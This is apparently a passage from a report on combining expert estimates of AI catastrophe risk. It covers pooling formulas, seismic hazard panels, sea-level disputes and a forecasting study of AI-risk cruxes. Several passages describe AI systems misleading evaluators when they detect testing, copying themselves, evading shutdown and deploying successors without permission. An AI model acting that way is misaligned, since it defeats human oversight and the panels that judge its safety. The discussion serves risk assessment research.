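The evidence is better for a more modest use of language models, which is testing the questions themselves. In the rerun of the ransomware study, the models' estimates of the average ransom were oddly low. The instructions listed both the share of victims who pay, 30%, and the amount they pay, $550,000, and the models' written reasoning showed that most of the personas had multiplied the two. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers moved to within 6% of the human median. A panel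 could test its draft questions on a language model and fix the ambiguous ones before nine people spend weeks answering them. It could also use a model to rerun an old elicitation when new evidence arrives. When Lorenz and Fritz added recent observations to the ice-sheet questions, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%.

General forecasting contests give less support for replacing people with AI. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, AI forecasting bots scored below professional forecasters in all four quarterly contests from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, although the gap was not statistically significant in one quarter. Claims that language models match superforecasters are also doubtful, according to the review, because researchers usually test the models on past events, and information about the outcomes can leak into the tests.

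If AI systems helped the panel reach a verdict on a training run, they would be estimating the danger of systems like themselves. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, particularly if more capable systems can tell that they are being evaluated. Accuracy on benchmark scores does little to remove this concern, since a system with a reason to mislead the panel could be accurate on questions the panel can check and still mislead it on others. Jackson and colleagues also expect officials to trust human judgment more, even where machines forecast equally well. For now, the nine members would do better to use language models to test their questions than to give a model a vote.

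## Combining estimates that differ by orders of magnitude

After a structured elicitation, the commissioner has nine estimates ranging from 0.01% to 40% and probably wants a single number. Pooling produces one by combining the estimates with a formula. When estimates are close together, the common formulas give nearly the same result. For these nine, the results range from 1.3% to 8.6%, so a commissioner with a risk ceiling of 3% would approve or refuse depending on the formula.

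### Three formulas

For n experts with estimates p₁ to pₙ, the arithmetic mean is

M = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

The nine estimates add up to 77.71%, which gives a mean of about 8.6%.

The median is the middle estimate when the estimates are sorted, or the mean of the middle two if there is an even number of them. The panel's median is 2%.

The third formula, the geometric mean of odds, first converts each probability p into odds, o = p / (1 − p). A probability of 20% becomes odds of 0.25, or one to four. It then multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability:

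O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and P = O / (1 + O).

For the panel, O is about 0.0129 and P is about 1.3%. This formula responds to ratios, so when estimates are small, moving one from 0.01% to 0.1% has about the same effect as moving another from 0.1% to 1%.

Changing the panel slightly shows which members drive each result.

| Formula | All nine members | Without the member at 40% | Without the member at 0.01% | Lowest estimate is 0.0001% |
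|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 8.6% | 4.7% | 9.7% | 8.6% |
| Median | 2% | 1.25% | 3.5% | 2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 0.8% | 2.3% | 0.8% |

The 40% estimate makes up more than half of the sum used to calculate the mean, and the three highest estimates make up 90% of it. The four lowest together make up less than 1%, so dividing them all by a hundred would not visibly change the mean.

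The geometric mean of odds depends heavily on how low the lowest estimate is. If only that estimate falls from 0.01% to 0.0001%, the result drops to 0.8%, about as far as it would if the member at 40% resigned. An estimate of exactly zero would make the result zero, whatever the other eight members believed. This matters because some prominent AI researchers call the risk effectively zero. If one of them gave the lowest estimate, the panel would have to ask what number "effectively zero" means. One in a million gives a pooled estimate of 0.8% and one in a billion gives 0.4%, but few people could say which of the two they believe.

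The median, like the result of a majority vote, doesn't change when an extreme estimate becomes more extreme. It can still jump if a member leaves, because the estimates next to the middle one are 0.5% and 5%.

### The case for each formula

The arithmetic mean follows if the commissioner believes that exactly one of the nine members has the right estimate but has no idea which. Each member then has a one-in-nine chance of being right, so the overall probability of catastrophe is the sum of the estimates divided by nine. The 40% estimate alone contributes 4.4 percentage points. The mean is therefore also the natural choice for calculating an expected loss.

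The assumption is questionable, however, because every member is probably wrong about something, and the number who hold each view depends on who appointed them. If the appointing official had chosen a second person who believes 40%, the assumption would give that view two chances in ten of being right, although nobody would have learned anything about AI.

A practical advantage of the arithmetic mean is that the averages for each part of a risk sum to the average for the total. Suppose two experts estimate the risk of catastrophe from deliberate misuse and from loss of control, treating the two as mutually exclusive. One gives 1% and 9%, and the other gives 9% and 1%, so both put the total at 10%. The arithmetic mean is 5% for each part, which also gives a total of 10%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 3.1% for each part, or 6.1% in total, although both experts put the total at 10%.

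The main theoretical argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether a panel updates on new evidence before or after pooling its estimates. Suppose the outside evaluators stage a drill to see if they can stop a training run in time, and they succeed. All nine members agree that success was five times as likely if the run is safe as if it leads to catastrophe, so each divides their odds of catastrophe by five. With the geometric mean of odds, the pooled estimate is 0.26% in either order. With the arithmetic mean, updating first gives 2.3% and pooling first gives 1.9%, so a panel with a ceiling of 2% could reach either verdict from the same evidence.

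Defenders of the mean can rightly reply that the member at 40% thought a failed drill more likely than the others did, so that member should lose some influence when the drill succeeds. Averaging first and then updating makes exactly this adjustment. Averaging the updated estimates with equal weights leaves it out. The mean is consistent if the commissioner reweights the members as evidence arrives, though this rarely happens on real panels.

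Jaime Sevilla made the opposing case in *When pooling forecasts, use the geometric mean of odds* (2021), and some forecasting data support it. In *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (2014), Satopää, Baron and colleagues tested formulas for combining forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. An adjusted version of the geometric mean of odds beat several common alternatives.

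Members gain little by exaggerating if the panel uses the median of their estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, taking the median of everyone's forecasts also improved accuracy considerably. But like a majority vote, the median doesn't reflect how serious the minority thinks the danger is.

None of this evidence comes from catastrophes. Forecasters usually score predictions by squared error, and by that measure a forecast of 0.01% beats one of 1% by only about 0.0001 when the event doesn't happen. A formula can therefore do very well in a tournament while being wrong by a factor of a hundred about rare events. Waiting for more evidence would not help the panel much. Its estimates cover ten years, and about 39 decades would have to pass without a catastrophe before the evidence favoured 1.3% over 8.6% by odds of 20 to 1.

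### Trimming, extremizing and weighting

Trimming removes the same number of estimates from each end before averaging. Removing the highest and lowest estimates lowers the panel's mean from 8.6% to 5.4%. Removing two from each end lowers it to 3.5%, and removing three lowers it to 2.5%. Removing four leaves only the median. On a panel like this, trimming almost always lowers the mean, even though it removes as many sceptics as worriers, because the high estimates contribute nearly all of the mean.

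Extremizing moves a pooled estimate further from 50%. The reasoning is that forecasters who each hold different evidence would be more confident if they shared it. Satopää and colleagues extremize by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one. With a power of 1.5, the panel's 1.3% becomes about 0.15%.

There are two reasons not to extremize here. The nine members have mostly read the same file, so they have few separate pieces of evidence to combine. And 50% is an odd starting point for a catastrophe. If the commissioner thinks a well-informed person would start from 0.1% before reading the file, then the evidence has raised the panel's estimate, and extremizing should raise it further. The same power of 1.5 then gives 4.4%, about 30 times the answer from a 50% starting point, and no set of resolved questions can show which starting point is right.

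A panel can give some members' estimates more weight than others. The weighted mean is w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, where the weights add up to one. Cooke's method bases the weights on members' answers to test questions. An official could also set them by judgement, but would then largely determine the result. For example, moving ten percentage points of weight from the member who estimates 0.01% to the member who estimates 40% raises the mean by about four percentage points.

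The result also depends on when the panel pools its estimates. In the earlier three-step example, one member put the steps at 50%, 20% and 1%, and another at 80%, 50% and 25%. Averaging their totals of 0.1% and 10% gives 5.05%, but averaging each step first and then multiplying gives only 3.0%. The second calculation leaves out the fact that the member who gives one step a higher probability also gives the others higher probabilities. A panel that splits its question into steps should normally have each member multiply their own estimates before it pools the totals.

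### When the argument itself may be wrong

Very low estimates have a problem that no pooling formula addresses. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that an argument for a tiny probability can itself be mistaken. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth. If their argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster is one in a thousand if it is, the overall risk is about one in a million. That is a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

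There can be mistakes in the theory, in the model built on it or in the arithmetic. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954, expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion.

Now take the panel member at 0.01%. Suppose there is a 5% chance that this member's argument is flawed, and that without it the member would accept the panel's median of 2%. The corrected estimate is

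0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 2% ≈ 0.11%,

which is eleven times the original. A member at 0.0001% would end up at 0.10% on the same assumptions. The hundredfold difference between them almost vanishes, and with it much of the trouble that tiny estimates cause for the geometric mean of odds.

The same doubt applies to high estimates. The argument for 40% also has many steps and rests on systems that nobody has built, so a fair panel would apply the correction to everyone. With the same 5% and 2%, the estimate of 40% falls only to 38.1%. Correcting all nine estimates lowers the panel's mean from 8.6% to 8.3%, raises the geometric mean of odds from 1.3% to 1.9% and leaves the median at 2%. The correction changes low estimates more in proportion and high ones more in percentage points, so applying it to everyone brings the results of the three formulas a little closer together.

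The sceptic may also say that a 5% chance of a flaw is far too low for an argument about superhuman machines. If the argument for 40% has a 50% chance of being flawed, and the estimate without it is 0.1%, the combined estimate drops to about 20%. The chance of a flaw would have to be about 95% to bring the estimate down to 2%.

Choosing the fallback is harder. Using 2% assumes that someone without an argument should start near the middle of the panel, but a sceptic could reply that the starting estimate for any proposed catastrophe of this scale should be far lower. Some members will also have allowed for their own mistakes, so correcting their estimates would count that doubt twice. The panel could ask each member for the three numbers in the formula separately, which would at least show which estimates of 0.01% already include a margin for error.

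### Two studies of the same earthquakes

American engineers ran into the difference between means and medians in the 1980s. The US Geological Survey had advised the nuclear regulator that a large earthquake like the 1886 one in Charleston, South Carolina, could happen elsewhere along the eastern seaboard. Two groups then estimated the danger to nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the regulator, covered 69 sites, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) covered most of them.

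Both groups produced hazard curves, which show how likely the ground at a site is to shake harder than a given amount in any year. Large earthquakes are rare in the region, so both relied heavily on expert judgement. They roughly agreed on which sites were most dangerous, but Livermore's mean estimates were consistently higher, and often much higher, according to a 1997 review by the National Research Council.

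*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the medians did not differ by nearly as much. But when the National Research Council plotted three widely separated sites, Livermore's median was well above EPRI's at two of them. Livermore's results also had a much wider spread.

A wide spread raises a mean far more than a median. Suppose four experts put the annual chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000, and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is still 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 1 in 4,800, or 21 times as high. (These figures are invented.)

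Livermore had an expert like the fifth one. One of the specialists it asked about ground motion, the strength of shaking at a given distance from an earthquake of a given size, became known as attenuation expert 5. For the department's own sites that had results from both studies, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992) recommended either keeping an older set of values or using the median curves from both studies, with expert 5 excluded.

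The U.S. Department of Energy's *Summary of LLNL/EPRI Ratio for Peak Ground Acceleration* (1992) shows how much difference this expert made. It divides Livermore's median hazard by EPRI's for shaking at a fifth of the strength of gravity, so a ratio of 1 means the two estimates are equal. The table gives the ratio at the typical site.

| Nuclear sites | With expert 5 | Without expert 5 |
|---|---|---|
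| All sites | 1.67 | 1.06 |
| Sites on rock | 1.75 | 1.02 |
| Sites on soil | 1.68 | 1.24 |

Leaving out one expert almost closed the gap between the medians at a typical site, but the average ratio across all sites fell only from 2.78 to 1.69. These ratios compare median curves, so they don't measure the expert's effect on the means. That effect was probably larger, because an average of numbers spanning several orders of magnitude depends mostly on the largest ones.

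Expert 5 was only part of the explanation. An early Livermore study attributed the discrepancy to three technical differences: the smallest earthquake each group counted, their ground-motion models, and a correction for local soil that only Livermore had made. None of these explained why competent scientists with much the same data had chosen such different inputs.

The two groups had also treated their ground-motion experts differently. EPRI's analysts held workshops and then chose and weighted three models themselves. Livermore asked each expert to weight a set of models, and kept discussion to a minimum to avoid influencing them. When Livermore interviewed experts again in the early 1990s, it asked them directly how strong the shaking would be for particular earthquakes at particular distances, and how uncertain they were.

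The National Research Council reports that the gap between the means shrank from orders of magnitude to small factors once Livermore's researchers accounted for how they had elicited the inputs. Budnitz and colleagues more cautiously say that no completely satisfactory explanation emerged. Either way, much of the apparent scientific dispute about earthquakes came from how the two groups had asked their questions and combined the answers.

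### The integrator

In 1993, the Department of Energy, EPRI and the regulator set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), with seven members under Robert Budnitz, to write guidance for future studies. For the most difficult questions, the committee proposed that a small team, called the technical facilitator/integrator, take responsibility for the combined result. The team usually has two or three people and needs at least one who knows the science and one who knows how to elicit judgements.

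In *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998) say the team's task is to represent "the center, the body, and the range" of the interpretations that informed specialists would give if all of them could take part. The team does not try to pick the correct answer. The experts on the panel serve as a sample of the wider community of specialists.

In the procedure for ground motion, a specialist first reviews the available data and circulates a paper. At a first workshop, proponents of different methods explain and defend them, and the facilitator repeats back each argument until people who reject it can state it accurately. The proponents then run their models for an agreed set of earthquakes and distances. Each panel member, now acting as an evaluator of all the models, sends in estimates and ranges.

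At a second workshop, the group examines why their estimates differ. The integrator questions any expert whose range is much narrower or much wider than the spread of estimates they consider credible. Members then revise their estimates privately. Next, they describe what they think the informed community as a whole believes, and the integrator uses both sets of answers to build a combined distribution. The members comment on a draft, while independent reviewers monitor the process.

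The committee distinguished agreement on an estimate from agreement that a distribution fairly describes what informed researchers think. Nine people who will never agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe might still agree on how informed researchers' estimates are distributed. Budnitz and colleagues found that experts reach this second kind of agreement much more easily.

They accept equal weights only if the experts are equally informed and credible, and are either independent or depend on each other to about the same degree. Since specialists in one field are never independent, the workshops are meant to give everyone the same data and arguments. Livermore had kept its experts apart, which left them unequally informed.

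The committee also allowed the integrator to give outliers less weight. In one earlier study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the scale, meaning total destruction, would strike throughout the northeastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give this view 20% of the total. But if the panel agrees that only one specialist in a hundred would support it, the integrator can give it a weight of 1%. The sponsors of the committee's report also warned that rigid equal weighting could let a single outlier drive the final result.

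Giving the AI panel member at 40% a weight of 1% and splitting the rest equally among the others would lower the mean from 8.6% to 5.1%, but it would be hard to justify. High estimates are common in AI. Nearly half of those who answered the broadest question in the 2023 survey gave 10% or more, although for a differently defined catastrophe. The committee's definition of an outlier also requires that the expert be unable to support the view with data or reasoning that the other experts accept. An integrator from either camp in AI could use that test to discount the other camp, as with the IPCC's rule on recording minority views. The minority may also be right, as it was about the ozone layer.

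The National Research Council convened a panel to review the committee's work. The reviewers liked the integrator and the two trial workshops on ground motion, the second of which ended in broad agreement. They were less sure that experts can judge what a whole community thinks about every relevant question. They also found the committee's formulas for combining estimates hard to follow, and suggested that combining by judgement might be at least as valid. They thought some of the statistics were more sophisticated than the data justified, and that the full procedure was so expensive that only major facilities would use it.

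Their doubt that an integrator can know what a community believes seems right, and it applies strongly to AI. Earthquake specialists at least agree roughly on who the other specialists are. An integrator for AI would first have to decide who belongs to the informed community, which raises the same problem as choosing a panel. The current earthquake guidance, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), avoids part of this problem. It refers to the range of "technically defensible interpretations", so the integrator has to judge arguments instead of guessing what absent colleagues believe.

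The procedure has remained in use, and analysts have also applied it in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan. Its continued use shows that regulators find it workable, but can't show that the results are accurate, because the ground shaking that matters most to a reactor may come only once in many thousands of years.

### The case for not combining

Even a careful integrator combines many distributions into one, and some researchers think this discards the most important finding, the disagreement itself. David Keith argued in *When Is It Appropriate to Combine Expert Judgments?* (1996) that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. If experts disagree because they have different theories of how the world works, the average of their estimates may not fit any of those theories.

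Two groups of climate researchers had this argument in print over a forerunner of the ice-sheet elicitation that later informed the IPCC's warning about a two-metre rise. For *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise* (2013), Bamber and Aspinall invited 26 leading specialists. Fourteen answered in 2010, and 13 of them answered again in 2012. They combined the answers using Cooke's weights, which they set from only four test questions. The combined estimate was a median rise of 29 centimetres from the ice sheets by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 84 centimetres.

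De Vries and van de Wal (2015), in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, objected that the analysis had largely left out the experts' strong disagreement about the upper end. They gave every expert equal weight and showed how far apart the experts were at each level of probability. For the rise with a 5% chance of being exceeded, their central figure was 53 centimetres, and the middle half of the range ran from 38 to 77, below the published figure of 84.

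They also pointed out that the experts had estimated how fast each of three ice sheets would be adding to sea level in 2100, but had not been asked about the total rise. To get a total, Bamber and Aspinall had to assume the shape of each distribution, how the ice sheets' contributions were related, and a steady increase over the century. When de Vries and van de Wal varied one assumption, the lowest possible contribution from each ice sheet, the upper figure ranged from about 70 to 117 centimetres.

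Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, replied that the critics had misunderstood the weights and adopted a worse formula. In their analysis, the critics' method amounted to averaging the experts' percentiles, which can mislead. In an invented example, one expert is sure that the sea will rise by 0 to 10 centimetres and another is sure it will rise by 90 to 100. Averaging their percentiles gives a confident forecast of 45 to 55, which both consider impossible. Averaging their probabilities instead gives each range a 50% chance and keeps the disagreement visible. Bamber and colleagues checked percentile averaging against test questions with known answers from 33 studies. In 18 of the studies, the resulting probabilities fitted the answers so badly that a standard statistical test would reject them.

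In *Response to commentary by J. L. Bamber, W. P. Aspinall and R. M. Cooke*, de Vries and van de Wal (2016) regretted calling their result a "consensus distribution" but stood by their main point. They noted that only five of the 13 experts had received more than a negligible weight, so readers were mistaking what was mostly the view of five people for the view of the field. They also could not reproduce the combined figures from the published tables.

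Bamber and colleagues have better evidence than their critics on which formula to use, because they tested theirs. But the critics were right about how much of the disagreement a reader should see, which a good score on test questions doesn't settle. The 2013 study printed every expert's range in a supplement, but officials rarely read supplements. The study's results also show how much the choice of formula can change the result. In 2010 and 2012, the experts were asked whether the recent loss of ice was part of a long-term trend. Equal weights gave a combined probability of about 60% in both surveys, while Cooke's weights gave 34% in 2010 and 50% in 2012.

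The same problem would arise if the AI panel published only its mean. Nine members who all believed 8.6% would produce the same mean as these nine, yet the commissioner should treat the two panels differently. With the divided panel, the commissioner has good reason to find out why one member says 0.01% and another says 40% before acting.

If the panel refuses to combine its estimates, a commissioner with nine numbers and a deadline will combine them somehow, perhaps by trusting the member who spoke best. The panel could therefore publish all nine estimates alongside the three pooled results. If the ceiling is below 1.3% or above 8.6%, all three formulas give the same verdict. Between those values, the verdict depends on the formula, so the panel should choose one before anyone submits an estimate, because afterwards every member can work out which formula favours their side.

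## Adversarial collaboration

A commissioner who receives nine estimates knows that one expert puts the risk at 0.01% and another at 40%, but not what evidence would narrow the gap. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree look for that evidence together. They agree on a test, write down in advance how each result would affect their views, and publish the outcome under all their names.

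### Kahneman's rules for working with an opponent

Scientists usually argue in print through a critique, a reply and a rejoinder, and few are persuaded. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed an alternative, which he named adversarial collaboration. He, Barbara Mellers and Ralph Hertwig set out a protocol for it in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001).

The opponents first find an arbiter, a colleague whom both trust to settle disputes about method. They then design an experiment together. Each tries to name a result that would change their mind, and says how they would interpret a result they don't expect. The arbiter writes these answers down so that nobody can later remember them differently. Both sides accept in advance that the first experiment will probably settle nothing. Each may propose a follow-up, because people whose prediction has failed quickly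 think of reasons why the test was unfair. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with only one opponent if the other quits. Otherwise they all sign one article. If the opponents still disagree, each adds a closing statement of a length they agreed on beforehand.

Kahneman and Hertwig used adversarial collaboration to study a well-known error. People who read about Linda, an outspoken former student who cares about discrimination, often say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. Hertwig thought the error would largely disappear if researchers asked how many of a hundred such women fit each description, but Kahneman doubted it. They ran three experiments with Mellers as arbiter, still disagreed about what the results meant, and wrote separate closing statements.

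An earlier collaboration, between Gary Latham and Miriam Erez in the 1980s, had more success. They had conflicting results on whether people work harder towards goals they helped to set. They designed experiments together, with Edwin Locke as mediator, and traced much of the conflict to how each laboratory had worded its instructions. Either of them could rerun the experiments in weeks, but nobody can rerun the arrival of superhuman AI, so collaborators on AI risk have to look for events before it that would count as evidence.

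### Eleven worried experts and eleven sceptics

The Forecasting Research Institute tried adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of their study in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

The institute picked 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) from its 2022 tournament. All had put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 below 1%, and had stood out for good reasoning and a collaborative manner. For the other side, it wanted people likely to put the chance above 10%. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and recruited 11 people, a mix of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. Because the institute chose people who disagreed strongly,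 the results are weak evidence about experts whose estimates fall between the two groups.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics had extra reading on AI risk and three question sessions with specialists, including one from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Participants debated on a private forum, where moderators stepped in when the tone became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes together.

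The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world's population stays below one million or its economy stays below $1 trillion a year.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

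The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptical group's at the start and still about 170 times at the end. Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4's release that spring. Another had shifted some probability to a future in which AI takes over but leaves people alive, which the definition did not count.

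Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. A sixth sceptic's estimate rose only because of a typing error in their first answer. One of the five saw about an even chance that events in the next seven years would change their estimate, almost certainly upwards. Someone who expects to be more worried later should already be more worried now, so this sceptic multiplied their estimate by ten, to 0.00001%.

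### Four explanations for the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. The simplest was that the two sides had never properly listened to each other, a common complaint about the 2022 tournament. At the end of the project, they asked everyone for the best arguments on each side. The sceptics and the concerned participants each summarised the other side's case in a way that closely matched that side's own summary. People can summarise an argument without appreciating its strength, but the results make simple misunderstanding an unlikely cause. A longer meeting may therefore not resolve a panel's disagreement.

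The groups expected different things to happen by 2030, but these differences accounted for little of the gap, for reasons that depend on how one measures a crux.

Expectations for the more distant future mattered more. A survey that one participant had suggested covered a wider set of harms from AI over the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or average human well-being below 4 out of 10.

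| When one of these harms first happens | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to more than 30% because the middle answer to each question can come from a different person.)

The two groups nearly agreed about the danger over the next thousand years, but the concerned participants placed almost all of it in this century, while the sceptics spread it over the next ten centuries. As in the 2022 tournament, both groups expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics expected slow progress in robotics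 and a long tail of tasks that still need people. They also gave a 20% chance, against the concerned group's 4%, that society would build powerful AI and then not deploy it widely.

This finding is useful because it shows that the sceptics don't think AI is harmless. Several of them already regarded a 1% risk as too high. But it doesn't help a panel whose question covers ten years, because the groups still disagree most about that period.

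The last explanation was that the two sides reason differently in general, not just about AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. Both groups used the same argument about long chains of events. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and the concerned participants said that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Benchmark results cannot settle which starting point is right.

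### What a crux is worth

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They narrowed these down to 33 for ten-minute forecasts, and studied four questions for about an hour each. Participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and the probability they would give to catastrophe if it happened. The researchers used those answers to calculate the probability of catastrophe after a "no".

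A good crux needs a real chance of going either way and has to make a difference when it does. Let u be a person's current estimate of catastrophe and c the probability they give to a "yes". Their estimate would become u₁ after a "yes" and u₀ after a "no". The value of the crux to that person is

V = c × D(u₁, u) + (1 − c) × D(u₀, u),

where D(q, u) = q ln(q/u) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − u)).

D measures how far an estimate has moved, much as Cooke's method measures how far an expert's record is from perfect calibration. D is larger for a move from 0.1% to 0.2% than for a move of 0.1 percentage points higher up the scale.

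Rosenberg and colleagues use an imaginary question to give a sense of scale. A concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% sees a 20% chance of a "yes", which would lower the estimate to 6.2%. A "no" would raise it to 29.7%. The current estimate must equal the average of the two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities: 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

A "yes" answer would move the estimate by D = 0.123 and a "no" by 0.0057. Weighting each answer by its probability gives the question a value of about 0.029. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.562 to the same person, so the question provides about 5% of the information that certainty would. At least half the people in each group had a real question worth that much to them, and for the median sceptic the best question was worth nearly 10%.

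The figure is only five percent, even though the question could cut someone's estimate by three quarters, because the cut is unlikely. The same arithmetic limits how far anyone can expect a sceptic to move. A person at 0.1% cannot, without contradicting themselves, expect more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or higher, because that possibility alone would put the average of their possible future estimates above 0.1%.

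Many popular questions turned out to have no value, because the answers would not change a forecaster's estimate of catastrophic risk. In the data that accompany the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* code, a sceptic with the alias Eve gives a 15% chance to a question about severe AI-assisted cyberattacks, but Eve's estimate of catastrophe is 3% whatever the answer. For the median person in both groups, the questions with zero value included whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment.

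### Why the best question closes so little of the gap

A separate measure shows whether the answer to a question would bring two people's views closer together. The most promising question by this measure was whether, by the end of 2030, the evaluation organisation METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group will conclude that leading AI models can devise effective plans for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down in the wild. This was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

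The pair in the middle of the ranking were a sceptic and a concerned participant with the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe in 2023 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave a "yes" a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22%. They expected the answer to narrow the gap by about 5%, to 21.48 points. (A plain weighted average of the gaps after a "yes" and a "no" is about 21.7.) Yael's estimate was about 115 times Blake's and would still be about 99 times as high after a "no".

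Discovering the dangerous abilities would push Yael and Blake further apart, because Yael would react much more strongly. They would move closer only if the abilities were not found, because Yael would then be a little less worried. Some sceptics would react more strongly than Blake. The median sceptic would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but saw only a 1% chance that the abilities would be discovered.

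Other questions did worse because the two sides were looking for different evidence. If experts agreed on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 2%, but the median sceptic's would not change. Among questions due by 2030, the most informative for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. The median sceptic would ignore those researchers completely, so that answer was more likely to widen the gap than narrow it.

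Better questions may exist, and Rosenberg and colleagues invited readers to suggest some. Each side had 11 people, so a different group of participants could also change most of the rankings. But seven years of evidence can reveal only a limited amount about a period that runs to 2100, and much of what divides these people concerns systems far beyond any that will exist in 2030. A panel judging the next ten years has a somewhat easier task, since early tests cover more of that period.

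### What has happened to the questions since

At least one question now has an answer, going by its wording. In 2023, participants estimated the probability that AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving one of several famous open problems, including the Millennium Prize problems. The median estimate was 10% in the concerned group and 20% in the sceptical group. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). A panel of Open Philanthropy researchers is responsible for the formal ruling.

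Both groups had underestimated AI, and the concerned group had done so by more. Yet the answer should hardly change their views on catastrophe. The median concerned participant had expected to put the risk at 20% after a "yes" and about 24% after a "no", and the sceptics' figures were 0.12% and 0.10%. A major advance can be a poor crux if neither side thinks mathematical ability is what makes AI dangerous.

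The autonomy question still appears to be open, though recent events have brought it closer to an answer. In September 2026, METR's president told a US Senate hearing about real incidents involving AI agents (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). By October, Anthropic was warning that models might soon be able to copy themselves, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*. Neither the testimony nor the warning is an evaluator's finding that current models have all three abilities.

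On a related question, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, and said it was plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. That threshold concerns how much AI speeds up AI research, and a model could cross it without being able to survive on its own.

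Another question in the study was whether an AI would, without being asked, write software that is better than itself at writing AI software, and deploy it without permission. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up AI research there. But faster research alone wouldn't make the answer yes, because the AI has to act unasked and without permission.

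These cases show how hard it is to write a crux that will still be clear three years later. "Avoiding being shut down in the wild" could mean that an AI rents servers under several names, so that one copy survives if another is shut down. It could also mean breaking into a guarded data centre, which is much harder. Two people who agreed in 2023 that the answer would change their views could easily disagree in 2026 about whether the question has been answered.

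They would also have to trust the measurement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A "no" in 2030 should reassure Yael only if evaluators could have found the abilities and were free to report them.

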